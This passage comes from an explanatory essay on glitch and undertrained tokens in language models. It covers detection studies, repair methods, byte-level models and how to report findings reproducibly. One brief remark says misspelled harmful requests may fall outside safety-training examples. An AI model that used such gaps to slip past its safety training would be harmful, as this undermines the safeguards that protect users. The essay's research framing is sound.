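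The mismatch between vocabulary and training text is a more robust finding. Land and Bartolo confirmed undertrained tokens in every model they tested, from companies on three continents and with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 entries. The counts are less reliable. Jamba had only 6 confirmed tokens, but its next-token probabilities are often unusually close to one, so few tokens fall below the 1 percent threshold. Land and Bartolo suggest that Jamba's unusual architecture may be responsible.

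Comparisons between methods also seem to hold when the tokenizer changes. Tang and colleagues' four repair methods ranked in the same order on all ten models, which use six families of tokenizers. They also got the same order of average scores when they counted only tokens that failed repetition, or only those that failed repetition or spelling. GlitchPatch used the same settings for every model, which suggests that the procedure transfers even though its tables do not.

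The gap between pretraining and post-training can affect inputs that contain no rare tokens, such as ordinary words split into unusual pieces, misspelled requests and common strings in unusual roles. Tang and colleagues cite Claude Opus 5's strange replies to "see the below —" as a recent glitch token, but *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes a model continuing what looks like an unfinished prompt. Replacing the tokenizer would probably not prevent these replies, because the new one would also have well-trained tokens for a dash and the words "see the below".

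A finding about this gap should therefore outlast most changes of vocabulary, though the evidence for it is thinner than for undertrained tokens.

### Models that read bytes

A model can also read text directly as bytes, without a learned vocabulary. Unlike a model with a byte-level tokenizer, it never receives bytes merged into longer tokens. It has at most 256 possible input values, plus perhaps a few special markers.

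Models without a tokenizer are slower because they have to process longer sequences. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is one token for GPT-2, five for GPT-4 and 18 bytes for a model that reads bytes directly. Land and Bartolo mention designs that compensate with special first and last layers, or by varying the amount of computation in the middle layers, but these had not been widely adopted in 2024. All ten models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026 use byte-pair encoding.

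Lists of glitch tokens would not apply to a byte model, because its vocabulary has no entry for a username, a lottery slogan or a fragment such as " practition". Non-canonical tokenization would also disappear, because single bytes allow only one way to split any text.

A byte model would still have 13 untrained inputs, the byte values that UTF-8 never uses. Eleven of them, hexadecimal F5 to FF, would start byte sequences longer than UTF-8 needs or characters beyond its range. The other two, C0 and C1, could only start two-byte versions of characters that already fit in one byte. These values would matter only if a program passed corrupted data to the model.

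A few other byte values can appear in valid text. F1 and F2 occur only in the encodings of characters that Unicode has not yet assigned, and such characters do turn up on web pages. A byte model could therefore have an input that is nearly untrained but easy to type or paste, which would be a small-scale version of the " SolidGoldMagikarp" problem.

StarCoder2's tokenizer has learned merges but lacks a token for the byte F1, and it replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker. A stray unassigned character in a file could therefore make the model treat the document as finished.

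Rare words would probably cause milder failures. The Abkhaz word for "population", which GPT-5 replaced with a Malayalam word, is also 18 bytes long. A byte model might not know what it means, but eight of its nine letters also occur in Russian, so their bytes are common and should be easy to copy. The remaining letter, "ԥ", starts with a much rarer byte, so a model might still get it wrong. GPT-J's success with nonsense strings suggests that familiar pieces are easy to copy in an unfamiliar order.

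The gap between pretraining and post-training would remain in a model that reads bytes. A message of only three dashes consists of common bytes, just as it consists of common tokens. A misspelled harmful request would still be a different sequence from the one in the safety examples. If a design groups neighbouring bytes before its main layers, how text is split could matter again, because the same word might be grouped differently depending on the text before it.

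Researchers could test these predictions by training a byte model and a byte-pair model of similar size on the same text, then having both copy rare strings and answer questions about them. The byte model should copy much better, and any difference in the answers would show how much of the problem comes from the vocabulary.

### Whether such findings are worth having

A new tokenizer removes almost every string on an old list, so it is reasonable to see the lists as curiosities. On this view, the cause is now clear and fairly dull, and the strings are too rare in practice to affect benchmark scores much.

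Others value the findings as an easily produced example of how strangely a model can behave on inputs unlike those it learned from. One model responded to a glitch token by spelling out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!", which a person would not do on seeing an unfamiliar written symbol. This difference is easy to overlook when a model answers ordinary questions fluently.

One objection is that it is unfair to compare a model's response to a glitch token with a person's response to an unknown symbol, because the person can break the symbol down into lines and dots, while the model receives the token as a single unit. Defenders of the comparison reply that people who gain sight or hearing late in life also meet sensations they cannot break down, and they don't respond with nonsensical statements.

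The comparison with people is still loose, because a language model has to choose a next token whatever it receives, while a person can stay silent. The dramatic outputs were also less typical than their fame suggests, since ChatGPT stalled on most of the 2023 tokens.

The better argument is that the behaviour seems unsurprising only once someone has explained the mechanism. GPT-2's vocabulary had been public since 2019, and anyone could have noticed that it contained usernames missing from most text. Yet Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by accident, and published their list in 2023. Other odd behaviours may also seem obvious only after somebody has found them. This is a reason for people who worry about how AI systems will act in situations that training did not cover to look for such cases in advance.

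Later work supports part of this view. Knowing the cause, Land and Bartolo could predict which strings would break closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, and many of the predictions held. They could not have done this if the problem were specific to one vocabulary. However, knowing the cause let them predict only that a model would fail, not that ChatGPT would write "distribute".

Glitch tokens are weak evidence about what models do in other unfamiliar situations. A lone divider is also an unusual input, but Opus 5 replied to it with fluent documents, unlike the evasions and insults that glitch tokens produced in 2023. The two failures have different causes and would need different fixes.

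Undertrained tokens are useful for experiments. It is usually hard to prove that an input is unlike anything in a model's training data, because nobody can search all of that data for similar examples. A placeholder token that the developers never used avoids this problem. A researcher can give its token ID to an open model before and after post-training and measure how the model's response to a completely unknown input changes. The experiment can be repeated with a new tokenizer if its vocabulary also includes unused placeholders, as many do.

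### Details that keep a finding checkable

A report of a glitch token is hard to check if it gives only the string and the name of the product. Readers also need to know which vocabulary and weights the model used, what sequence of tokens it received, and how that sequence reached it.

The name of a tokenizer is often not enough to identify how it splits text. A library update changed how OLMo's tokenizer split runs of spaces, and StableLM2's tokenizer had an error in only one of its two available versions. Settings can also change the result, as Willison described in 2024 for the tokenizer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default it turns the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the single special token 32001, but with an option that splits special tokens it produces six ordinary tokens. A report should therefore give the library version and any settings that differ from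 the default.

The checkpoint matters because lists of glitch tokens differ between models with the same vocabulary. A name such as "ChatGPT" is too vague because OpenAI can change the model behind it at any time. Many companies offer dated versions through their APIs, such as claude-3-haiku-20240307, which Land and Bartolo used in their tests. For an open model, the exact weights file identifies the checkpoint.

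Reporting token IDs removes doubt about how the tokenizer split the text. cl100k allows many punctuation marks at the start of a token, so "$PostalCodesNL" is a single token that includes the dollar sign. Adding a space before it changes the split, so someone who copies the string into a new sentence may unknowingly test several harmless tokens instead.

A token ID is only useful together with the vocabulary it comes from. The token " davidjl" has ID 23,282 in GPT-2's vocabulary, but that ID refers to a different token in most other vocabularies. If a company does not publish its tokenizer, the token count from its API is a partial substitute.

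A report should say whether the researcher sent text or token IDs, because the effect of a non-canonical sequence will disappear if someone pastes the same words into a chat. Reports of failed replications should include the same information, because a string that works normally through a website may still cause errors through an API that adds a different system prompt.
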